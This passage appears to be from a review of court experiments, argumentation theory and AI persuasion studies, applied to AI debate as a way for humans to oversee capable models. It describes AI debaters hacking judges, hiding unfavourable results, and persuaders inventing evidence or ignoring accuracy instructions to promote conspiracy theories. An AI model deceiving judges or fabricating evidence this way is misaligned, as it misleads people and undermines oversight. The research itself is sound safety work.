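*Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (Block, Parker and colleagues, 2000) measured whether judges reached the right answer, which neither of the experiments above did. In each case, Mr. Right should win and Mr. Wrong should lose, and a hidden fact discredited Mr. Wrong. A third participant, the referee, had to decide between them. The experimenters varied who controlled the questioning and who knew about the hidden fact.

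*Deterrence, settlement, and litigation under adversarial versus inquisitorial systems* (Guerra, Maraki and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment with two procedures. In the adversarial procedure, the parties had complete control over developing and presenting the facts, and the referee did nothing until it was time to decide. In the inquisitorial procedure, the referee had complete control over the inquiry and the decision, and the parties were only witnesses with an interest in the result. The experiment therefore had the active judge that Damaska thought essential, which the 1972 experiment lacked.

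The experiment also varied what Mr. Right knew. In one version, only Mr. Wrong knew the discrediting fact, and Mr. Right had no idea what it might be, which economists call private information. In the other, Mr. Right received a clue about what Mr. Wrong was hiding, so the two parties' information was correlated.

The inquisitorial procedure revealed the hidden fact more often and led to more accurate decisions when information was private, but the adversarial procedure did better on both measures when information was correlated.

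An invented case illustrates the reversal. A man sells a used car after his mechanic has warned him that the brakes are failing. The buyer crashes and sues him. If she knows nothing about the mechanic, her right to question the seller helps her little. She can ask whether he knew of any problems, and he can talk about how well the car ran. A referee in charge of the questioning knows no more than she does, but can question both of them at length, follow up on vague answers and keep the seller from filling the time with his own story. Now suppose the buyer has found a garage receipt dated a week before the sale. She can ask what the mechanic told the seller that day, and she has every reason to keep asking. A referee without the receipt might never ask about the mechanic.

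On this reading, the opponent has an advantage only with both a motive to expose the fact and some idea of where to look. The experiment also suggests that rules about sharing information before a trial may matter as much as the choice between the two procedures, because requiring the seller to hand over his repair records would turn private information into correlated information.

Of the court experiments, this one is the most informative about AI debate, because it varied the procedure and the information separately and had a known right answer. But it was a laboratory game in which a single fact settled the matter once it was revealed. Many disputes depend on how to weigh many facts, or on how to interpret facts that everyone knows.

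### When the decisive fact never comes out

In some of these cases, the questioning failed to reveal the hidden fact, and the referee had to decide without it. *Decision making in the absence of successful fact finding* (Block and Parker, 2004) analysed those cases separately to test two predictions from economic theory.

One was Shin's prediction that an adversarial judge will do better because the judge can draw conclusions from a party's failure to prove its case. Instead, inquisitorial referees were more accurate when the fact stayed hidden. The working-paper version, *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (2000), reports that the decision-makers did not reason in the way Shin's model supposes. The comparison is imperfect because the two procedures may have left different kinds of cases unresolved. Still, the result is a reason not to count on judges to interpret a party's silence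 correctly, which requires them to work out what an honest party could have shown.

The other prediction came from Dewatripont and Tirole, whose model implies that advocacy leads to moderate outcomes when both sides have something to say. The data agreed, as adversarial referees were more inclined to divide the disputed amount equally. When one party should win outright, an equal split avoids the worst mistake but is always partly wrong. If the buyer of the car deserves $10,000, a referee who splits the difference gives her $5,000, however the argument went.

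### Competing experts

Another common complaint about adversarial trials is that rival expert witnesses confuse jurors. *Nothing but the Truth?* (2008), by Cheryl Boudreau and Mathew McCubbins, reports an experiment on whether competition between two experts makes them truthful, and whether jurors can then trust them enough to make better decisions. According to Guerra and colleagues' summary, competition led the experts to tell the truth, and the jurors' decisions improved.

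That result is encouraging for debate, but it may not apply to machines. If experts lose nothing by lying and nobody can check their claims, simple theory predicts that an expert who gains from one verdict will recommend it whatever the facts are, and that jurors will ignore both experts. People in experiments often tell the truth even when they would gain by lying, perhaps because they dislike lying or expect others to see through it. To the extent that competition worked for these reasons, the result depends on who the experts are as well as on the rules.

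### What the contest costs

Guerra and colleagues ran an experiment on behavior before and during a trial. A potential defendant first decides whether to pay for precautions that make an accident less likely. If an accident happens, the two parties can settle. If they don't, they go to court, where each spends money and the higher spender wins. The experiment represents the judge's own inquiry as a head start for the party in the right, meaning a careful defendant or the victim of a careless one. A larger head start represents a more inquisitorial procedure.

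With $100,000 in damages at stake, their formulas give the following results if both parties play optimally:

| Head start for the party in the right | Total spending at trial | Chance that this party wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | 50% |
| $40,000 | $60,000 | 58% |
| $80,000 | $20,000 | 82% |

The head start also changes what people do before the trial. In the model, a careful and a careless defendant both settle for $50,000 when there is no head start. With a head start of $40,000, the careful one settles for $30,000 and the careless one for $70,000, so people have more reason to be careful. But the head start also makes a trial cheaper, so the two sides save less by settling and may settle less often.

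The participants mostly behaved as predicted. Under the more inquisitorial rules, they spent less in court, settled less often and took more care, though the difference in care was not always statistically significant. Careful defendants also won more of their cases. The experiment supports the economists' worry about wasteful spending. It can't show that inquisitorial judges are better at finding the truth, because under its rules the judge's inquiry always helped the party in the right. A judge with a mistaken theory of the case would help the wrong side.

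### How much the advocate matters

*How Much Difference Does the Lawyer Make?* (2012), by James Anderson and Paul Heaton, uses a natural experiment in Philadelphia. The city assigned one in five murder defendants who couldn't afford a lawyer to its public defenders, effectively at random, and the others to private lawyers appointed by the court. On average, the two groups should therefore have been equally likely to be guilty and faced equally strong evidence.

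Compared with appointed lawyers, public defenders reduced their clients' murder conviction rate by 19%, their chance of a life sentence by 62%, and their expected time in prison by 24%. When Anderson and Heaton analysed the data with the methods of earlier studies, which had no random assignment, they found much smaller effects. This is another reason to distrust comparisons between groups of cases that may have differed from the start.

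Judges and lawyers they interviewed blamed the way the city organised and paid for appointed counsel. Low fees gave the appointed lawyers little reason to prepare, and they often worked alone. Public defenders had salaries and worked in teams, with investigators to help them.

Anderson and Heaton had no independent record of who was guilty, so they couldn't tell which lawyers brought verdicts closer to the truth. But if both groups contained the same share of murderers, the two conviction rates can't both have matched it. A large part of the outcome depended on who the defence lawyer was, which was unrelated to what the defendant had done. The judge and the prosecution were supposed to correct for a weak defence, but evidently didn't fully do so. A stronger advocate can also sway an AI judge.

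### Experts who drift towards their side

A court could more easily notice a weak advocate than an honest witness whose judgement has shifted. Daniel Murrie and colleagues tested for such shifts in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to review the same offenders' files and score how dangerous each offender was, using two standard instruments. The researchers randomly assigned each expert to a side, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

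Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give the same people higher risk scores than experts who thought they were working for the defence. The gap reached 0.85 standard deviations in some comparisons. It was larger on a checklist of psychopathic traits, which requires judging someone's character, than on an instrument based mostly on countable facts such as age and previous offences.

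Cross-examination, the usual remedy for a biased witness, works best on someone who is hiding something, but these experts gave opinions they could defend in good faith. If each side hires an expert, the two biases may partly cancel out, as long as they are equally large and the judge averages the scores. A judge who instead picks the more persuasive expert adopts that expert's full bias.

Lawyers seem to have the same tendency. *The Adversarial Bias* (2025), a review in a law and social science journal, argues that playing an adversarial role biases people in the legal system towards the side they represent when they interpret evidence. Lind and colleagues may have seen an early sign of this bias. Their partisan students passed on slightly more harmful facts when they faced another partisan than when they faced a neutral lawyer. The students who did this also tended to overestimate how much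 of the evidence favoured their side, so they may have mistaken some harmful facts for helpful ones.

### A fair hearing and a correct verdict

Much of the enthusiasm for adversarial procedure comes from how people feel about it. In *Adversarial or Inquisitorial*, Crombag (2003) recounts that Thibaut and Walker's participants always preferred adversarial procedures when given a choice, whichever procedure their own countries' courts used. Thibaut and Walker also claimed that the adversarial procedure was better at establishing the facts, but the 1972 experiment gave no direct evidence for this, as Damaska had objected.

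*The truth-justice tradeoff* (Sevier, 2014) found that people tend to regard adversarial procedure as fairer and inquisitorial procedure as better at getting to the truth. The study measured perceptions of accuracy rather than accuracy itself, and the results of Block and colleagues suggest that neither procedure is more accurate in every case. But Sevier's findings do show that people who prefer adversarial trials don't necessarily believe that such trials find the truth.

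Adversarial procedure is appealing partly because the people affected can choose what to say and what to keep private. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *From Inquisitorial to Adversarial*, found the same appeal and the same danger outside the courts, in how communities on the chat service Discord handle harassment complaints. Volunteer moderators usually run the inquiry, and users often have to hand over private conversations without knowing what the moderators will do with them. Letting users decide what to disclose would protect their privacy and could make the process feel fairer, but it would also let them leave out messages that put the others in context, or forge a screenshot.

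### What carries over to AI debaters

The result about hidden facts applies most directly to AI debate. Two debaters who have read the same story are in a better position than Mr. Right with his clue, because each knows everything the other could be hiding. A proposer that has run a program 20 times and reports only the 12 runs that worked has private information, and a critic who sees only the report may not know what to ask. Developers can often fix this by giving the critic the complete log. When they can't, for example because only the proposer has learned the decisive fact, the experiment gives some reason to let the judge lead the questioning.

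Equal speaking time may distort the balance of evidence more than unequal effort did among the law students. If 30 passages in a long report support one answer and ten support the other, but each debater has room for only five quotations, the judge sees five on each side. Either debater can claim that many more passages support their answer. The judge would do better to ask for a random sample of the relevant passages, or to have the debaters commit to a count that the judge can spot-check.

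Giving both sides to the same model largely removes the inequality that Anderson and Heaton found. AI developers also have a possible remedy for expert allegiance that courts lack, because a human expert can't forget who is paying. Developers can show the same evidence to a fresh copy of the model that has no side, and see whether its assessment differs from the debaters'.

Other parts of the court evidence apply poorly to AI debate. The law students searched harder when their case was weak because they lost points for gathering facts, and an AI debater has no such reason to limit its search unless its developers penalise searching. AI debaters may also differ from human experts in how willing they are to tell the truth when competing. Much of the public's attachment to adversarial trials comes from concern for fairness to the parties, which hardly matters when the parties are two copies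 of a program with no stake in the question. A person who reads their debate may still feel that both sides had a fair hearing, and trust the verdict more than its accuracy warrants.

The laboratory advocates were also inexperienced. They argued briefly before judges they didn't know, and had little chance to learn what those judges would fall for. But an AI debater may argue thousands of cases before the same judge during training.

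## Argumentation theory and the psychology of group reasoning

Most of the court experiments compared procedures by their results. Philosophers and linguists who study argumentation ask instead whether the participants argued reasonably, regardless of who won. A judge can apply their criteria even when nobody knows the right answer. Psychologists have tested when arguing brings people closer to the truth.

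### Kinds of dialogue

The philosopher Douglas Walton, in *Informal Logic*, sorts dialogues by how they start and what they are for. He lists six types, and a later chapter, *How the Context of Dialogue of an Argument Influences Its Evaluation*, adds discovery as a seventh:

| Type | Starting point | What each participant wants | Aim of the dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion dialogue | A disagreement | To win the other over | To settle or clarify the issue |
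| Inquiry | A claim that needs proof | To find and check evidence | To prove or disprove the claim |
| Discovery | Unexplained facts | To find a good hypothesis and defend it | To pick the best hypothesis to test |
| Deliberation | A practical choice | To coordinate plans | To decide on the best course |
| Negotiation | A conflict of interests | To get the best deal | A settlement everyone can live with |
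| Information-seeking | Missing information | To get it or give it | To pass the information on |
| Quarrel | A personal conflict | To hurt the other verbally | To bring out what lies behind the conflict |

A move that is proper in one type of dialogue can be improper in another. In an inquiry, participants cooperate and build only on premises they all accept as established. In a persuasion dialogue, each side presents only what helps its own case and argues from premises the other side accepts, whether or not those premises are true. A debater who builds on a judge's false belief is therefore making an ordinary move in a persuasion dialogue, although AI researchers would call it judge hacking.

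Walton treats trials as a kind of persuasion dialogue. He ranks the formal debate, in which a referee or an audience picks the winner, just above the quarrel. The referee isn't the target of the debaters' personal attacks but may still admire a fallacious argument as good tactics, so Walton doesn't consider good debating a reliable sign of good reasoning.

Walton also warns about unnoticed shifts from one type of dialogue to another, as when a wage negotiation turns into a quarrel. A judge who reads a debate as an inquiry will assume that the debaters have reported everything relevant. Developers invite this mistake when they tell a critic to be honest and impartial but reward it as an opponent.

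### Ten rules for a critical discussion

Frans van Eemeren and Rob Grootendorst, who founded the pragma-dialectical school in Amsterdam, worked out rules for one kind of persuasion dialogue, the critical discussion. Its purpose is to resolve a disagreement on the merits. As van Eemeren and Andone explain in *Argumentation and communicative practices*, it has four stages. One party makes a claim that the other doubts, they agree on roles and starting points, the first party defends the claim against criticism, and they decide whether the defence succeeded. *The Rabbit In The Hat* (2002) reproduces the rules, which amount to the following:

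1. Neither party may stop the other from making a claim or doubting one.
2. Anyone who makes a claim must defend it on request.
3. Criticism must address the claim that the other party actually made.
4. A defence must be relevant to the claim.
5. Parties may not disown their own unstated premises or invent unstated premises for the other side.
6. They may not pretend that a premise is agreed, or deny one that is.
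7. A defence is conclusive only if it uses a suitable type of argument correctly.
8. The reasoning must be valid, at least once the unstated premises are filled in.
9. If the defence fails, the claimant withdraws the claim. If it is conclusive, the other party withdraws the doubt.
10. Parties must express themselves clearly and interpret each other with care.

Van Eemeren and Grootendorst justify the rules by showing that they block the classic fallacies, and by arguing that anyone who mainly wants to settle a dispute would accept them. Neither justification guarantees that following the rules leads to truth. Two people who share a false premise can follow all ten rules and agree on a false conclusion.

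Rule 2, the duty to defend a challenged claim, is clearly useful to a judge. Hahn and Oaksford, whose criticism Walton discusses, question why it should cover every separate claim, since a party who ignores a challenge risks little except failing to persuade. Walton replies that the risk is larger when a third party is watching, because the audience will wonder why someone made a claim that they can't support.

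The duty to withdraw a defeated claim, rule 9, conflicts with the debater's incentives. Suppose Alice's assigned answer is that a new bus lane has made a street safer. She says that accidents fell from 40 a year to 30. Bob shows that the police stopped counting minor collisions when the lane opened, and that the old method would have counted 41. In a critical discussion, Alice would withdraw the claim about accidents, and her conclusion too if she had no other support for it. But conceding would lose her the debate, so she says that cars are driving more slowly. Bob points out that the speed readings come from a different street. Alice replies that residents feel safer. Bob has defeated two of her arguments and her third is much weaker, yet she is as firm about her answer as she was at the start.

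A judge can make up for this by crossing out each defeated argument. But a judge who mainly remembers that Alice gave three reasons may side with her. Some AI protocols now avoid the problem by letting a debater concede.

Van Eemeren and Peter Houtlosser later added that real arguers always try to be effective as well as reasonable. Arguers choose which points to raise, adapt them to the audience and look for the best wording. Van Eemeren and Houtlosser call this strategic manoeuvring, and consider it legitimate until it breaks one of the rules. Training on verdicts rewards an AI debater for being effective, but the debater has a reason to be reasonable only if the judge notices and punishes violations.

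### Which arguments survive

Phan Minh Dung (1995), in *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning*, developed a mathematical way to keep track of defeated arguments. An abstract argumentation framework consists of a set of arguments and a list of which ones attack which, regardless of their content. A set S of arguments defends an argument *a* if every attacker of *a* is attacked by some member of S. F(S) is the set of all arguments that S defends. The most cautious way to decide which arguments to accept is to start with the empty set and apply F repeatedly until the set stops changing.

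Suppose a painting is genuine, and a debate about it produces three arguments:

- *a*: The painting is genuine, because a laboratory dated its canvas to 1650.
- *b*: The laboratory tested the canvas of another painting.
- *c*: The laboratory's photographs show this painting.

Argument *b* attacks *a*, and *c* attacks *b*. Nothing attacks *c*, so F(∅) = {*c*}. Since *c* defeats the only attacker of *a*, the next step gives {*a*, *c*}, and after that nothing changes. The result depends on how far the debate gets:

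| What the debaters have said | Survivors |
|---|---|
| *a* | *a* |
| *a* and *b* | *b* |
| *a*, *b* and *c* | *a* and *c* |

Argument *b* is false all along, but the method accepts it until somebody answers it. The method would also accept *c* if the photographs were fake and nobody objected.

If *a* and *b* attack each other and there is no third argument, the cautious method accepts neither. Dung also defines more permissive methods, under which either {*a*} or {*b*} is an acceptable position. A judge faces this situation when two debaters directly contradict each other. Later researchers added preferences, so that a strong argument can survive an attack by a weak one. But the judge in an AI debate must then decide which argument is stronger, even though the framework was meant to limit the effect of the judge's errors.

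According to Prakken (2018), in *Argument*, the idea behind such logics is that an argument supports its conclusion only if someone *can* defend it against counterarguments. A debate shows only whether someone did defend it, which gives the same result when the debaters find every important attack and have room to make it. In an obfuscated argument, Bob can't locate the false step, so the attack that would defeat the argument never enters the framework.

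### Should arguing be a contest?

Philosophers have debated for decades whether people should argue as adversaries. Janice Moulton (1983), in *A Paradigm of Philosophy*, criticised her profession for associating aggression with success and for treating attack as the proper way to test a view. According to *The Adversarial Method* (2013), a commentary on her paper, philosophers who use no other method come to see every question as a contest. They build arguments to defeat largely imaginary opponents, such as someone who doubts the external world exists. They also turn practical problems into a choice between two extremes, such as absolute individual rights and the greatest total benefit.

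Another commentary, *The adversary paradigm*, stresses that a view can have many faults that no counterexample will expose. It adds that the method needs a steady supply of people to assert the opposite view, however implausible. Assigned-side debate deliberately creates such opponents.

Trudy Govier (2021), in *Reflections on Minimal Adversariality*, defends the view that anyone who supports a claim is committed to rejecting whatever contradicts it. She calls this minimal adversariality and believes that all arguments involve it. She distinguishes it from ancillary adversariality, such as hostility, name-calling and dogmatism, which arguers can avoid.

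Govier's original defence, from 1999, had six steps. If I hold X, I think X is correct, so I think its denial is incorrect, and so I think people who accept the denial are mistaken. When I argue for X, I argue against its denial, which makes those people my opponents. Govier now admits that several of these steps are doubtful. For example, someone exploring how a theory might be justified doesn't have to believe it. Her new, simpler defence is that people offer arguments to support a conclusion, and they can't support it properly without answering the objections to it.

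John Casey (2020), in *Adversariality and Argumentation*, argues that arguing involves opposition even between people who agree. He reasons that an argument aims to change someone's beliefs, and people can't directly choose what they believe, so the listener isn't fully in control of the result. Sharon Bailin and Mark Battersby take the other side. They think people inquiring together will raise objections because they want the right answer, without anyone having to try to win. Catherine Hundleby (2013), in *Aggression, Politeness and Abstract Adversaries*, accepts that controversy can be productive but thinks Govier's model assumes idealised arguers and ignores the unequal conditions in which people argue.

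Stevens and Cohen (2021), in *Angelic devil's advocates and the forms of adversariality*, consider the devil's advocate as a middle position: a cooperative arguer who plays the opponent for the sake of the argument. People need one because they easily convince themselves that the balance of reasons favors their own view. The ideal advocate would press every serious objection and never go too far, but Stevens and Cohen doubt that real people can do this: "We need angelic devil's advocates when we argue but cannot have them." An AI debater with an assigned side has a similar role, but it also gains from pressing bad objections if they persuade.

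Almost everyone in this dispute wants somebody to raise objections, but they disagree about whether people will do so without wanting to win. Bailin and Battersby can reasonably expect this of colleagues who share a goal, but AI developers can't assume that a model shares theirs. Govier's argument doesn't establish the need for a contest either, because two sides can defend opposing claims without one's reward depending on the other's loss. A critic could attack a solution and be rewarded for being right about it, as long as someone could tell when the critic was right.

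### Biased speakers and careful listeners

Mercier and Sperber, in *Why do humans reason?* (2011), offer a psychological reason to think that arguing helps. They propose that human reasoning evolved to persuade others and to evaluate their arguments, which would explain why people often reason badly alone. A speaker who wants to persuade looks mainly for reasons on one side and can leave the listener to find the weak ones. The listener has to be more careful, since a bad argument could mislead them, but they would also lose by rejecting a good one. If they are right, people will be biased when they produce arguments and fairly good at judging other people's.

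Trouche, Johansson and colleagues tested this in 2016 by asking participants to solve reasoning problems, explain their answers, and then evaluate explanations presented as other people's, one of which was their own. More than half of those who didn't notice rejected their own explanation, and they were more likely to reject it if their original answer had been wrong.

Debate divides the work in the same way, with biased debaters producing the arguments and a judge only evaluating them. But Mercier and Sperber's theory concerns listeners who evolved among speakers of roughly their own ability, so it gives less reason to trust a judge who hears a much more capable AI.

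### How much discussion helps

Most of the evidence on groups comes from the Wason selection task. In a typical version, four cards show E, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to check the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back? Many people choose E and 4, but the answer is E and 7. A vowel behind the 7 would break the rule, whereas nothing behind the 4 could. Few people solve the problem alone, but many do in groups:

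| Experiment | Correct alone | Correct in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Moshman and Geil, 1998 | 9% | 75% |
| Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007 | 9% | 50% |
| Mercier and colleagues, 2016 | 20% | 63% |

Members copying someone who already knew the answer can't explain all of the gain in the first experiment. If 9% of people can solve the task alone, a random group of six has about a 43% chance of including at least one such person. Some groups must have worked out an answer that none of their members would have found alone.

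*Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argument* describes six studies in which participants estimated how well individuals and groups would do on the task. Every sample, including one of psychologists who study reasoning, underestimated how much discussion improved performance. Participants still underestimated it after learning the correct answer or solving the problem in a group.

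The benefit does not require a shared goal either. *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?*, a 2007 experiment by Maciejovsky and Budescu, also tested competitive auctions in place of discussion. Participants in the auctions had conflicting incentives but learned as much as the discussion groups did. The researchers credit the pooling of information and the feedback from payoffs. Such feedback is useful when payoffs depend on the correct answer, which an experimenter can arrange, but AI debaters get their feedback from a judge who may be wrong.

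Competition can also make people hold back what they know. In a 2018 study by Domberg, Köymen and Tomasello, pairs of children aged five and seven had to justify their decisions in a game. When competing, they withheld arguments they knew. They gave more arguments when cooperating, including more that considered both sides.

### When discussion fails

Laughlin and Ellis (1986) studied when a member with the correct answer is likely to convince the group. The group has to agree on a system of reasoning, such as arithmetic, and have enough information to solve the problem. The members who are right need the ability, time and motivation to show why, and those who are wrong must understand enough to recognise the correct answer. The card problem meets these conditions because anyone can ask what would follow from a vowel behind the 7. In AI debate, the judge is in the position of the members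 who don't know the answer. When the debaters are more capable than the judge, the last condition is the most likely to fail, since the judge may not understand a correct demonstration.

Groups can also fail because their members all make the same mistake. If 90% of people share a misconception, then in more than half of randomly chosen groups of six, every member will have it. On the card problem, such a group may still find the right answer by reasoning. But if all six think that Sydney is the capital of Australia, reasoning won't lead them to Canberra, and they may become more confident as they remind each other how large and famous Sydney is. *The effect of diversity on group decision-making* (2024) analyses 500 online discussions of the card problem and finds that groups do better when their members bring and discuss more varied ideas.

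Assigning sides in a debate guarantees that someone will argue that Canberra is the capital of Australia. The judge still needs a reason to believe that debater, such as an atlas, because two conflicting assertions don't show which is correct.

Many questions have no answer that one person can demonstrate to another, such as how much economic growth a country should give up to protect its forests. When people who lean the same way discuss such a question, they often end up with a more extreme version of that view, which psychologists call group polarization. Each member mostly hears new arguments for the side they already favored. Opposing debaters would at least give a judge arguments for both sides, but the judge couldn't settle the question by checking a step, as they could with the cards, and would have to decide whose values to accept.

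## Does truth persuade better when nobody answers back?

How much a judge gains from hearing an opponent depends on how well the judge would do after hearing only one side. If people believed true claims more readily than false ones, a single AI adviser might be enough. Several large experiments have tested this by having an AI try, unopposed, to persuade people of true or false claims.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

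*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. People named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence that it was true from 0 to 100. Only those whose first rating was between 25 and 75 took part. An AI then argued for or against the theory in a short text conversation, and participants rated their confidence again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so an AI that argued against a theory was nearly always defending the truth.

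The average changes, in points, were:

| Model | Rise in belief when the AI argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

The instructions allowed the AI to invent evidence in every row except the third. Under those conditions, truth had no consistent advantage. The differences in the first two rows could easily be due to chance, and among the newer models, Claude did better when promoting the theory and Gemini did better when debunking it. After GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, one participant went from 49% to 99% confident that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour.

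Debunking did produce more large changes. In the first experiment, it moved 16% of participants by at least 40 points, compared with 7% when the AI promoted the theory. Truth may therefore have an advantage in changing someone's mind completely. But a small change may be enough for a judge who only has to pick a winner, since someone at 45 crosses the midpoint by moving six points.

Truth also had a larger effect on what people were willing to say publicly. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post before and after the conversation. Debunking reduced the share who would post in favor of the theory by 23.9 percentage points, while no model that promoted the theory raised it by more than 8.8. People may be more careful about what they publish than what they privately believe.

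### Restricting the AI to accurate claims

Telling the AI to use only accurate arguments reduced the share of false claims it made when it argued for the theories from 23% to 6%. It also cut the AI's ability to promote the theories by nearly two-thirds but had little effect on its ability to debunk them.

Part of the reduction came from the about 15% of conversations in which the AI didn't argue for the theory. In many of these it began by setting out the facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and participants' belief fell by 14.4 points on average. But when the AI did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of its earlier effect. It could select suggestive facts and leave out the context that explained them, much as Alice chose which cracks in the bridge to mention, so a judge who checked each statement separately would find little wrong.

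The rule also works only if the model follows it. Costello and colleagues allowed GPT-5.2 to invent evidence, but it usually argued against the theory it was supposed to promote, and belief fell by 14 points. The other new models lied freely. Of the claims they made in favor of the theories, 41% of Claude's were false, compared with 82% of Grok's and 89% of Gemini's. Claude still raised belief the most and Gemini the least, so the models that lied more were not more persuasive, though three models are too few to establish a pattern. A debater rewarded only for winning might ignore an instruction to be accurate.

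### Questions with a right answer

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) used a ten-question quiz to measure whether an adviser helps people answer correctly, which a confidence rating doesn't show. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for getting the quiz takers to choose an assigned answer, which was correct about half the time. They gave the same persuasion task to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model.

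| Adviser | Accuracy when it argued for the right answer | Accuracy when it argued for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

The last column shows that a quiz taker gains nothing from an adviser who is equally likely to argue for either answer. The more persuasive adviser helped more when it was right and did more harm when it was wrong. This arrangement is close to consultancy in which the consultant is told which answer to defend.

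The quiz takers showed some discernment. Their compliance with Claude fell by about 1.6 points per question when it argued for wrong answers, but didn't fall significantly when it argued for right ones.

### When being right helps

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) examines when truth has an advantage. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In one question, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and participants had to say on which day it is half the size it will be on day 10. The correct answer is day 9, but the AI sometimes had to argue for day 5.

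When an AI disagreed with participants, and its track record couldn't affect the comparison, it persuaded 81% of them if its answer was true and 71% if it was false. Nearly all of this gap came from people who had been confident in their own answer. In the researchers' statistical model, true answers were about one percentage point more likely to persuade participants who started out 50% confident, and about 17 points more likely to persuade those who started out 90% confident. Confident participants were harder to mislead when they were right, but only slightly harder to correct when they were wrong.

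This result is discouraging for debate, since judges most need help on questions where they know too little to be confident. Developers can't solve the problem by choosing confident judges, because participants in these experiments were wrong on 45% of the questions they answered with at least 90% confidence.

The advantage also depended on conversation. When the AI merely stated an answer, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. In conversation, some false answers were hard to defend even against an untrained listener. In the sourdough problem, GPT-4.5 conceded in 54% of conversations when it had to argue for the wrong day. This supports the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the listener can do the calculation. But there were no concessions on 11 of the 30 questions. Arguments can also make a falsehood more convincing. *Deceptive AI systems that give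 explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports an experiment with 1,192 people in which deceptive explanations were more persuasive than honest ones.

Participants learned which advisers to trust only when they saw the correct answers. An AI that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded 61% of these participants on the fifth question, compared with 95% for an AI that had always been right. Without that feedback, the figures were 89% and 90%. A judge in a series of AI debates would normally have no such feedback, although developers could provide some by mixing in questions with known answers.

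A skilled persuader may also depend less on being right. In the one experiment that tested both human and AI persuaders, humans succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for true answers and 33% when arguing for false ones, while GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time. The gap was 32 percentage points for humans and 15 for GPT-5, but that difference could be due to chance.

### AI against champion debaters and canvassers

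An AI's persuasiveness matters more if it can argue just as persuasively for false claims as for true ones. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 conversations. In three of the four experiments, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a 100-point scale before and after a text conversation. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation. The AI changed opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did, and by 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

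In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to a charity. Those who had talked to the AI gave nearly 15 pence more on average than those who had talked to canvassers with professional fundraising experience.

The AI's main advantage seems to have been how much information it could deliver. It wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. Coaching didn't significantly improve the debaters, even though they could practise against the AI and see what it would have said in their place. But when the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' original speed and message length, it tied with the coached debaters. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned also fell, by more than their ratings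 of its warmth.

Across the groups of persuaders, the total number of claims was a better predictor of how far opinions moved than the number of accurate claims. This comparison rests on 13 group averages, and the limits changed both length and speed at once, so the experiment can't establish exactly why the AI lost its lead. Still, participants were poor at noticing falsehoods. Whether they thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

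Optimising an AI for persuasion can make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tested 19 language models on 76,977 people. One method generated at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one that another model predicted would change the person's opinion most. This is a form of best-of-N, a simpler substitute for training. It made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive and led them to make more claims. Telling models to emphasise facts and evidence made them 27% more persuasive than just telling them to persuade. Where such methods made the AI more persuasive, they also tended to make it less accurate. Developers who reward an AI for convincing a judge, with no opponent to challenge false claims, should expect the same pressure towards inaccuracy.

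### What a length limit changes

Capping the length of replies can remove the advantage of volume, but it doesn't always reduce persuasion. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that participants believed, and varied one feature of the conversations at a time. The AI was no less persuasive when its replies were half as long, when a single tailored message replaced the conversation, or when participants were told that it was a debate. Only forbidding facts and reasoned arguments made it substantially less persuasive.

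The two results are compatible. The limit in the policy experiments was much tighter, cutting messages by about four-fifths, and also slowed the replies. The topics differed too. One well-chosen fact may be enough to undermine a conspiracy theory, while an argument for a policy may depend on many considerations. If so, a short limit would hurt honest debaters most when their case consists of many modest points, as in Kovařík and Carey's model.

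A limit also makes checking easier. Suppose a false case depends on one false claim and the judge has time to check four claims at random. The judge has a 33% chance of finding the false claim if the case contains 12 claims, and an 11% chance if it contains 37. However, a limit doesn't help an opponent who needs more words to refute a claim than the other side needs to make it. If a rebuttal takes twice as many words as the claim, an opponent with the same word limit can answer only half of the claims, whether there are 12 or 37.

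### What an opponent might add

Of these studies, the conspiracy experiments came closest to including an opponent, because they ended with a correction. After an AI had promoted a theory, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues had a second AI rebut the first one's false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving it 5.8 points below where it had started. The person who had become 99% sure about the chemicals dropped to 10%. In the fourth experiment, participants also had a corrective conversation after debunking, and the effect of the debunking persisted.

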